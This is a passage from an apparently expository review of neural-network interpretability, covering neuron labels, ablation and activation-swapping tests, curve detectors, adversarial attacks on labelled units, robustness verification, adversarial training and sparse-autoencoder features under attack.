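$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on airplanes and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

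One way to test whether selective units matter most is to remove units and measure the damage to the network. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

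Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that performed best on new images were more robust to the removal of units than the five that performed worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units, or optimising images to activate them, may be misleading.

However, they measured selectivity only for classes, and say their results may not apply to units that are selective for features. For example, a unit that responds to wheels would fire for cars, bicycles and tractors, so it could have low class selectivity even if it fit its label perfectly.

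Zhou, Sun and colleagues, several of whom had also developed network dissection, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a unit. They removed a unit labelled "bed" from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 points for "bedroom".

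Each class has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points, which by itself would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, a few large drops could occur by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions. The damage from removing single units was more concentrated in particular classes than the damage from removing random directions. Removing the five most informative units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the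 top ten reduced it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested the link between labels and roles directly by training a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, using only the unit's overlap scores from network dissection. They trained it on units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. It predicted the right class for 38.67% of the units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. We can therefore infer a good deal about a unit's role in the network from what it responds to, at least in this layer, although the classifier was wrong for most units.

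The measurements by Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. can both be correct, because Zhou et al. also found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its overall importance. But a better test of a label such as "bed" is how much accuracy falls on particular classes when the unit is removed, since the label doesn't imply that the unit matters for recognising waterfalls or airports.

### Adding doors and removing trees

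In an image generator, researchers can see a unit's effect in the picture itself. Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic image. The units in such a network fire before the image exists, so the label "tree" describes what appears in the finished picture when the unit is active, not something the unit has detected.

Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches, picked the 20 units that best matched trees, and set them to zero. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

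They then did the reverse with the 20 units that best matched doors. At a chosen place in the image, they set each unit to the activation it normally exceeds only 1% of the time. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, and each door's size and style suited its surroundings. The same change almost never produced a door on a tree or in the sky.

This result is strong evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by label and the predicted object then appeared or disappeared. It also shows that the units don't produce a door by themselves. Later layers combine the units' activations with the surroundings, so "door" describes what the units contribute in a place suitable for a door.

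But this evidence concerns groups of 20 units, and even removing 20 tree units left almost half of the tree area. A single unit can match its label less closely. In a network that generates kitchens, one "window" unit's activation predicted whether an image would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy. The network often generated large windows while the unit was inactive, so other units can apparently produce windows too.

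The experiments with generators also don't address the adversarial argument, because a generator receives random numbers rather than a photograph, so its input has no visible content that a unit's response could fail to match. These experiments show that units can have meaningful effects, but not that a unit in a classifier responds to what its label names.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

Ablation can show that a unit matters without showing what information it carries. Huang and colleagues used a more specific intervention to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Suppose a neuron is labeled "years", and the model correctly completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers rerun the prompt, but replace the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer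 "2001".

In their notation, the label passes if

$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

for every pair of prompts $b$ and $s$. The left side is the model's answer to prompt $b$ when neuron $a$ has the value $z$, which it had on prompt $s$. The right side is the model's normal answer to $s$. This is a harder test than ablation, because random damage might stop the model from answering "2024" but would rarely make it answer "2001". Huang and colleagues designed the test for tasks that the model already solves, so that a failure says something about the neuron and not about the model's ability.

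The researchers examined labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations, which together covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. They expected the information to be spread over many neurons, so they swapped groups of neurons, from the 1% with the best-scoring labels for a concept up to an entire layer.

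On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than simply picking the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words. Most of these labels would therefore be little better than random selection for choosing which neurons to change when editing the model's behaviour.

Swapping enough neurons changed the answers as expected, so the information was in the network. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. This is evidence against taking a label such as "years" to mean that the model stores the year in that neuron. It doesn't prove that single neurons have no role, because a neuron could contribute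 too little to change the answer alone, and other tasks might give a different result.

The results may differ from those of the ski-resort experiment partly because the researchers chose units differently. Bau and colleagues found the classifier's most important units and then read their labels, so their result left out units with good labels but little effect. Huang and colleagues started from the labels, which is a fairer test of how reliable a randomly picked label is. The networks, labelling methods and tests also differed, so the results don't show that units in image classifiers are generally easier to label.

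### The curve detectors

The fullest case for any label concerns ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argue that these units detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. They offer seven kinds of evidence:

1. Optimised images for the units show curves.
2. The photographs that activate a unit most contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
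3. The units respond as expected to computer-drawn curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and don't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. When someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates one unit, that unit stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts.
5. The incoming weights form an understandable procedure. Simpler curve units in an earlier layer excite a curve detector if they fire at positions along the curve.
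6. Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
7. The researchers built a replacement by setting all of its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so together they make a stronger case than any one of them alone. For example, many of the photographs that most activate one of the units show clocks, so the photographs alone might suggest that it detects clocks. Tests with drawn curves rule that out, but they can't show how the unit behaves on cluttered, real photographs.

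*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the tests on this unit in more detail. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves with the wrong orientation, and patches with no curve. Strong activations corresponded closely to the first two groups. Some drawn curves raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

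The unit also fired weakly on many patches that he had not sorted as curves. When patches are weighted by how strongly the unit fired, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. He may have mislabeled some of the rest, because a closer look at what had excited the unit revealed faint curves that he had missed. Cammarata and colleagues accept that the unit may have misfired in other cases.

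The hand-built replacement is the most demanding test, because it requires an account of how the unit works and not just when it fires. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that their artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The comparison used drawn curves, and the artificial units were worse at ignoring colour and texture. The hand-set weights therefore seem to capture the main procedure, but not everything the original weights do.

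None of the seven kinds of evidence includes an attack on the units. The photographs and drawings are samples of ordinary or simple images, and the constraints on optimised images remove the fine patterns that an attacker would use. Olah and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't fully rule out some other, rare cause of firing.

The argument from the weights comes closest to covering adversarial images, because the weights determine the unit's response to every possible image. But Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. These may have little effect on ordinary images, but an attack could make their effects add up, and someone who read only the large weights would miss this.

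In the drawings, barely visible changes to a curve's angle or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the detectors "fragile and non-robust". They expect changes to individual pixels to have worse effects, and recommend studying attacks on particular neurons. The hand-built units would be useful for this, because if an attack on a natural unit did not affect its hand-built counterpart, the weakness would probably lie in the weights that the counterpart leaves out.

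The method also takes a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors, but they spent months. They believe that a quick look usually reveals a unit's main function, but it can't provide most of the evidence on the list. Test images of airplanes are harder to draw than test images of curves, though Olah and colleagues suggest using three-dimensional models for units that respond to objects such as dogs' heads.

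### Backup units and fooled units

A label can still be right if ablating its unit doesn't have the expected effect, because other units may compensate. The 37 units that match "airplane" in ResNet might do this for one another. The sentiment neuron was duplicated in this way, since classifiers did almost as well without it.

The training method affects how redundant a network's units are. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step, so the network had to work without any particular unit. Removing single units from that layer after training reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. Network dissection also identified far fewer interpretable units in that layer. However, single units in the preceding layer became more important.

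Removing groups of units together can reveal this kind of duplication, but only if researchers know which units to group. Units with the same label are an obvious place to start, but the backup could also be in unlabelled units or in a direction spread across the layer.

Even when ablation supports a unit's label, an adversarial image can still fool the unit. The damage from removing the "snow" unit supports the claim that the network uses it to recognize snow, but Bau and colleagues' attack on a ski-resort photograph suppressed the unit while the snow was still plainly visible.

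Researchers could test how much a misfire matters by running the network on an attacked photograph while setting the "snow" unit to the activation it had on the original. If the network recognised the ski resort again, the misfire was necessary for the attack to work. If the answer stayed wrong, the other changes were enough to fool the network.

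## Worst-case tests and training units to resist attack

Restoring the "snow" unit's activation would show how much a misfire matters, but someone has to find the misfire first. A worst-case test searches for the inputs most likely to make a label wrong. If the search finds none, a proof can sometimes show that no such input exists within a certain distance of a photograph.

### The margin of a unit

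A unit's margin on a photograph is the size of the smallest change that makes it fire without its concept, or fall silent with it. For a photograph $x$ that doesn't show the concept, the margin is

$$m(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(x+\delta) > t$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $a$ the unit's activation and $t$ its firing threshold. For a photograph that does show the concept, the condition becomes $a(x+\delta) \le t$. Guo and colleagues ran a similar search the other way round, since they fixed the size of the change and looked for the largest shift in activation.

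Suppose unit 150, the "airplane" unit, is inactive on a photograph of a dog. If an attacker finds a change of two brightness steps per pixel that pushes the unit's peak activation above 23.4, the margin is at most two steps. A better search might find a smaller change. If a proof also shows that no change of up to half a step can do this, the margin is between half a step and two steps.

A small margin doesn't always mean the label is bad. If the unit's peak activation on a photograph is already 23.3, a tiny change can push it over the threshold, even if the unit is a very good detector. Margins are more informative for photographs where the activation is far from the threshold. The change must also be too small to alter the visible content, because a unit labelled "airplane" should fire if the attacker paints an airplane into the picture.

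### Proving that a unit cannot fire

The simplest proofs use interval bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which replaces every number in the network with a range certain to contain it and calculates the ranges layer by layer.

Take a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.4. For the input (0.5, 0.3), its sum is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The second input has a negative weight, so the sum is lowest when the first input is low and the second is high:

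$$\text{lowest} = 2(0.4) - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0, \qquad \text{highest} = 2(0.6) - 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.6$$

A ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the output lies between 0 and 0.6. If the unit's threshold is 0.7, no change of up to 0.1 can make it fire. Changing both inputs by $\epsilon$ raises the sum by at most $3\epsilon$, so the exact margin, the smallest change that takes the sum from 0.3 to 0.7, is 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

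For a whole layer, let $\mu$ be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and $r$ half their widths. The ranges of the sums then have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $|W|$ is the same table without minus signs, and $b$ holds the biases. In the example, $\mu'$ and $r'$ are both 0.3. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

The bounds are exact for this unit but can become loose in later layers. Suppose the layer also contains an exact copy of the unit, and a unit in the next layer subtracts the copy's output from the original's. The result is always 0. But the calculation uses only the range of each output, 0 to 0.6, so it gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6 for the difference. If the later unit's threshold is 0.3, interval bounds can't rule out that it fires, although it never does.

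Exact methods avoid this problem, but in the worst case they have to check every possible combination of active and inactive units. They can also find failures that attacks miss. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts couldn't make a network misclassify a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a 2. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence for a label, especially if the attacker didn't try very hard.

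In 2018, proofs of this kind were practical mainly for small images. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep their interval bounds tight. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they could guarantee the right answer for all but 2.23% of test images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, they couldn't guarantee it for 93.87%, even with changes of at most one brightness step per pixel.

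Verification methods have improved a lot since then. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But leading verifiers now calculate provable bounds on each neuron's value. Researchers can extract these bounds, so they could use the same tools to test a labelled unit, although most proofs concern the network's final answer.

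Checking many photographs would take less computation if researchers could reuse parts of one proof in another. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that how well this works varies significantly between layers and datasets, even in networks trained to give worst-case guarantees. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier checking programs could certify answers that were not safe, and wrote a replacement that they formally proved correct.

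A worst-case test of a label could combine attacks and proofs. Suppose someone takes 1,000 photographs without airplanes and allows changes of one brightness step. An attack makes unit 150 fire on 700 of them, and a verifier proves that no allowed change can make it fire on another 100. The remaining 200 are undecided, so an attacker could make the unit misfire on between 70% and 90% of the photographs. Such a proof covers every allowed change, but only to the photographs checked, whereas the guarantees from Yan and colleagues concern new photographs drawn at random.

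### Using labels to predict failures

Researchers can also use a label to predict which new inputs will fool the network. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with labels that combine concepts using "and", "or" and "not". They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Their method starts with single concepts, keeps the ten labels with the highest overlap, extends each with another concept, and repeats. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average overlap from 5.9% to 9.9%. One unit's best single-concept label was "bullring", but with longer labels they found that it responds to most kinds of sports field.

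Mu and Andreas then looked for units that contribute strongly to a scene for a surprising reason, and edited photographs to exploit them. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples. One unit responds to water that isn't blue and contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", in this network and in several others. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, ResNet-18 classified the photograph as a clean room, but other networks didn't consistently do the same.

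The same approach worked on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One unit fires when the second sentence contains "nobody", which makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". In one pair, the first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen. Mu and Andreas changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but the network answered "contradiction".

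The researcher Stephen Casper argues that this is a good way to test any interpretation. If an interpretation helps someone understand a network well enough to exploit it, that is evidence that the interpretation is useful. Copy-paste images also test a label on scenes that are rare in ordinary datasets, such as an igloo in a corridor.

However, Mu and Andreas present selected examples and don't report how often such predictions fail. The network kept its original answer when the pasted object was too small, and one of their other examples was less reliable than the igloo even at larger sizes. The edits also affect many units, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the labelled unit caused it.

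Researchers can also find these attacks without a label. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022), by Casper and colleagues, introduces a program that searches for natural images to paste into others. It reproduced every successful copy-paste attack on ImageNet networks that they knew of, without human involvement. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) adds that the attacks tend to be much easier when the two classes are related. A fair test of a label would therefore compare its predictions with the results of pasting in random objects of the same size.

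Copy-paste edits test whether a label captures a unit's odd responses as well as its typical ones. They don't support the argument from adversarial examples, because the edits are visible.

### A defence built on face neurons

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, used meaningful neurons to detect attacks on a face-recognition network. To find neurons for noses, for example, they looked for neurons whose activity changed when they replaced the nose in a photograph but stayed about the same when they pasted the original nose onto other faces. They then made a second version of the network by strengthening the neurons for parts of the face and weakening the others. They treated a photograph as attacked if the two versions disagreed about it. They reported detecting 94% of attacked photographs, with false alarms on 9.91% of normal ones.

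The abstract of Carlini's 2019 paper *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* is the single word "No". Carlini attacked the original network without taking the defence into account, and tried different wrong identities until the original network and the defence's altered copy made the same mistake. This always succeeded, with a median of 25 attempts, and the defence detected none of the final images.

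Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, got the same result with the default settings. When they changed one setting from 60 to 5, the defence detected the attacks it had missed. This is weak support for the method, because an attacker could repeat the search against the new setting. They also don't report how many normal photographs the defence would reject with that setting. The neurons weren't reliable under attack, even though they may well respond to noses and eyes on ordinary faces.

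### Retraining units to ignore attacks

If attacks make units misfire, one response is to retrain the network until they no longer do. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on attacked images. In 2017, Dong and colleagues added a term that also keeps the hidden units stable:

$$L = \alpha\,\ell(x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*, y) + \beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2$$

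Here $x$ is a real image, $x^*$ its attacked version and $y$ the correct class. The first two terms penalise wrong answers on each image. The last term penalises any change the attack causes in $\phi$, the activations in the last convolutional layer. Without this term, a network could learn to give the right answer while its hidden units still responded wrongly. Dong and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

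After retraining, the attacked images that most activated a unit showed much the same things as the real images that most activated it. This was true even for high-level units, which had previously followed the attacker's target. The layer as a whole also became more stable. The table shows the two distance ratios from the original experiment before and after retraining, and the drop in top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

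| Network | Distance from true class | Distance from target class | Loss in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 3.89 points |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.92 | 3.72 points |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 → 0.98 | 0.76 → 0.87 | 1.38 points |

An attacked image was now about as close to real images of its true class as those images were to one another. It was still closer than usual to the target class, but less so than before.

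These results are less impressive than they look, because Dong and colleagues reused attacked images computed against the original networks. The retrained networks classified between 41% and 46% of these images correctly, but a simple one-step attack that changed pixels by five brightness levels reduced their accuracy to between 3.6% and 10.2%. The ratios therefore show that the units resist old attacks, but give little information about their margins against new ones.

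The 2019 follow-up by Dong and colleagues is a stricter test because they generated new attacked images for each retrained network. They used network dissection to count the units that matched a concept on these images.

| Network | Object units under attack, original → retrained | Texture units under attack, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.2% → 11.3% | 12.1% → 18.8% |
| VGG-16 | 6.4% → 17.4% | 2.9% → 14.1% |
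| ResNet-18 | 6.1% → 6.8% | 4.3% → 15.0% |

Only VGG-16 recovered many of its object units, and it still had about half as many as the original network had on real images. The gains for textures were larger, partly because the retrained networks also had more texture units on real images. Retraining therefore changed what some units respond to, as well as making them more stable. It also reduced the networks' accuracy on real images by 5.6 to 12.3 points.

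### What units in robust networks respond to

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found a more striking change in ResNet-50 after training it on attacks of size up to 3.0, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, an attack of size 3.0 changes each value by about two brightness steps.

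They then optimised images to activate single units in the last layer before the class scores. For an ordinary network, the results mostly looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. For the robust network, recognisable patterns appeared without penalties, random transformations or learned image models. Different starting images led to the same pattern for a given unit, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Stopping the optimisation early let them add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while keeping the rest recognisable.

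Engstrom and colleagues also altered one photograph to give the layer nearly the same activations as a second, unrelated photograph. In an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly like the first. In the robust network, they couldn't match the activations closely without a change much larger than 3.0, and the altered photograph then resembled the second one. This matters for labels because a "stripes" unit is responding correctly if making it fire requires adding visible stripes.

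This is further evidence that optimised images can be recognisable without constraints from researchers. But adversarial training is itself a constraint that favours patterns people can see. Engstrom and colleagues describe it as a way of imposing human preferences on what a network learns. The optimisation also makes very large changes to the images, so it shows what activates a unit strongly but not how small a change can push the unit over a threshold.

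Zimmermann and colleagues included a robust ResNet-50 in their study of how well people can predict the responses of units. Its optimised images helped participants significantly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's did. Real photographs were still far more helpful, and with them the robust network had no clear advantage.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared units in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Units in the adversarially trained networks tended to respond to smoother patterns and fewer kinds of input. More of them detected textures and colours, and fewer detected objects, which fits the results of Dong and colleagues' follow-up. In AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but not ResNet-50, the filters also became much smoother on average, which helps to block fine noise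 before it reaches later layers.

When Chen and colleagues showed the robust networks pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the networks classified them by shape about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary networks. Yet the robust networks' hidden units showed no strong preference for shape. A network can apparently recognise shapes by combining many units that detect simple features, so its "cat" answer may become more reliable without any single unit becoming a better cat detector.

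This limits what retraining can tell us about an existing label. If someone retrained the network that contains unit 150 and found a stable airplane unit, the label "airplane" might be right for the new unit, but that would not show that it had been right for unit 150.

### Limits of adversarial training

Guo and colleagues found that adversarial training makes units much less sensitive to small changes. But the training covers only changes of a particular kind and size, and it doesn't always work even for those. Under attacks of size 3.0, Engstrom and colleagues' robust network classified 35.16% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.13% for the ordinary network. The robust network was less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 57.90% compared with 76.13%.

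Resistance to attacks doesn't necessarily carry over to other kinds of image change. Chen and colleagues applied 15 common kinds of corruption to photographs that both the ordinary and the robust version of a network had originally classified correctly. The robust GoogLeNet was 38.8% accurate on the corrupted images, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary one, and the robust ResNet-50 was 48.8% accurate, compared with 56.9%. The robust AlexNet did better than the ordinary one. Even if a unit's label stays accurate under tiny pixel changes, it could still be wrong in fog or when another object is pasted into the picture.

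More recently, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tested whether adversarial training also makes language models easier to understand. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, one normally and one with attacks. The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, not the words themselves. Both copies remained more than 99% accurate at completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

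Elimadi then measured how much of each model was needed for the task. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that can reproduce a behaviour. To test a circuit, Elimadi kept its connections as they were and gave all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

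where $Y$ is how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the model with all connections swapped scores −4 and the circuit scores 3.2, the faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90%.

| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
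| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Each model has 32,491 connections. Explaining nearly all of the ordinary model's behaviour takes about half of them, compared with about 6% for the robust model. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the numbers are approximate, but the advantage at 90% and 95% faithfulness also appeared in other robust models and with a different training text. A sparse autoencoder also used 26% fewer features for the task in the robust model, but that model's circuit wasn't smaller at every level of faithfulness.

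It's not yet clear why adversarial training has these effects. Elimadi cites earlier evidence that robust models have less superposition because they represent fewer features and mostly drop non-robust ones. But he also cites 2025 work by Leonard Bereska and colleagues showing that adversarial training can increase the number of features. His own results come from one small language model, one type of attack and one task on which the two versions performed equally well. They don't show that the labels on single neurons became more accurate.

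A faithful circuit can also fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits, including the one for the task with names, behaved differently from the model even on normal inputs from their own tasks. Searching for the worst case can therefore reveal errors in an explanation without making invisible changes to the input.

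## Whether single neurons are the right thing to label

Most of the labels discussed so far are for single units, and that choice may be what makes them unreliable. If a network spreads each feature over many units, a label on any one of them would be unreliable even without an attacker. Researchers should then label something else, such as a direction, which combines many units.

### Units and random directions

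Szegedy and colleagues raised this possibility in 2013. For a given unit, they looked up the test images with the highest activations. They then did the same for random directions, ranking the images by

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_nh_n$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in the layer and $v$ a list of random weights. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit, both for handwritten digits and for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole, not in its individual units.

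Their evidence consists of a few sets of top-scoring images, which they judged by eye. Bolukbasi and colleagues' later experiments with BERT suggested that a pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a network uses a direction or a unit. The 2013 result is stronger evidence against interpreting units by their top-scoring images than for the claim that units are nothing special.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues made a stricter comparison in 2017, using network dissection. They rotated a layer's activations, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. Rotation loses no information, so a classifier could do just as well with the rotated activations. But the rotated layer matched far fewer human concepts, so by this measure units are interpretable more often than random directions.

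Single units are probably easier to interpret than random directions because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. A ReLU turns the sums (3, −1) into (3, 0), removing whatever the second unit would have passed on. It doesn't do this to other directions, so useful features may tend to line up with units during training. But random directions are a weak baseline, and a better choice of directions might still be easier to interpret than the units.

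### Several meanings, or none of them

Olah and colleagues' unit for cats, foxes and cars is polysemantic, meaning it fires for several unrelated kinds of visible content. Suppose it fires on 100 photographs, of which 50 show cats, 30 foxes and 20 cars. The label "cat" has a precision of 50%, but "cat, fox or car" has a precision of 100%, so a longer label describes the unit correctly, though awkwardly.

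An attack creates a different problem. If an invisible change makes the same unit fire on a photograph of a lake, the picture contains no cat, fox or car, so listing more visible things in the label won't fix it. Dong and colleagues counted both kinds of firing as evidence that units are "ambiguous", which makes it easy to miss that they may need different remedies.

Adversarial examples and unreliable neuron labels could share a cause. If a layer stores more features than it has units, one unit helps represent several features, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps between them. Separating the features would then make labels more accurate on ordinary photographs, and might also make the labelled features harder to attack. But if a unit recognises cats partly by a texture that people don't notice, a separate "cat" feature could rely on the same texture and be just as easy to fool.

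### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The sparse autoencoder is the most popular tool for this separation. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the standard version works as follows:

1. Researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs and record the activations $x$ in one layer.
2. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$. In their experiments with the language model Gemma 2 2B, it turned 2,304 numbers into 73,728.
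3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features, $\hat x = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. A language model then usually labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

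Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features: cars in the direction (1, 0), dogs in (0, 1) and cats in (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is polysemantic because it responds to both cars and cats. If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 1.2 times "car" plus 1.6 times "dog", or as 2 times "cat". The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so using "cat" gives the lower penalty.

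This should produce cleaner features if a network's activations are sums of a few directions out of many. Early autoencoders for small language models found recognisable features, such as one for DNA sequences and one for legal terms. But a photograph of a car and a dog could produce exactly the same activations as in the example, and the autoencoder would then report a cat. The method relies on such combinations being rare, and an attacker can create them on purpose.

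The encoder also computes each feature like an ordinary unit, as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, so many small changes in the input can add up. The training objective does not reward features for staying the same under attack.

### Features under attack

In 2025, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* tested features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by changing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts. The researchers searched for the token that most changed the set of strongest features. On average, only 20% to 30% of the original set remained after the attack. When they tried to imitate the features of an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text's features.

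The attacks could also switch more than 60% of the individual features they targeted in most settings, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never fire on any text. The results are averages over attacks at every position in a text, so an attacker who could choose the best position would do better.

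A different word is visible and may change what a text means, unlike a tiny change to an image, so a test with synonyms is closer to the original argument. When a language model suggested ordinary synonyms, without searching for harmful ones, 66% to 73% of the strongest features remained, and none of the individual features selected for the test switched on or off.

The researchers also checked whether their attacks had changed the language model or only the autoencoder's description of it. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the classifiers' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The broad property had survived in the model even though most of the strongest features had changed. This counts against relying on the features, though a broad property can also survive when many specific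 details change.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the worst case among texts with the same meaning. They took Wikipedia sentences, chose a word with several senses in each sentence, and made new versions by replacing one earlier word with a synonym. For every layer, they recorded the model's activations at the chosen word in each version and drew a box spanning the lowest to the highest value of each activation. They then searched the box for the point that changed the 20 strongest features most.

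They measured the overlap between the original set $A$ and the new set $B$ with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

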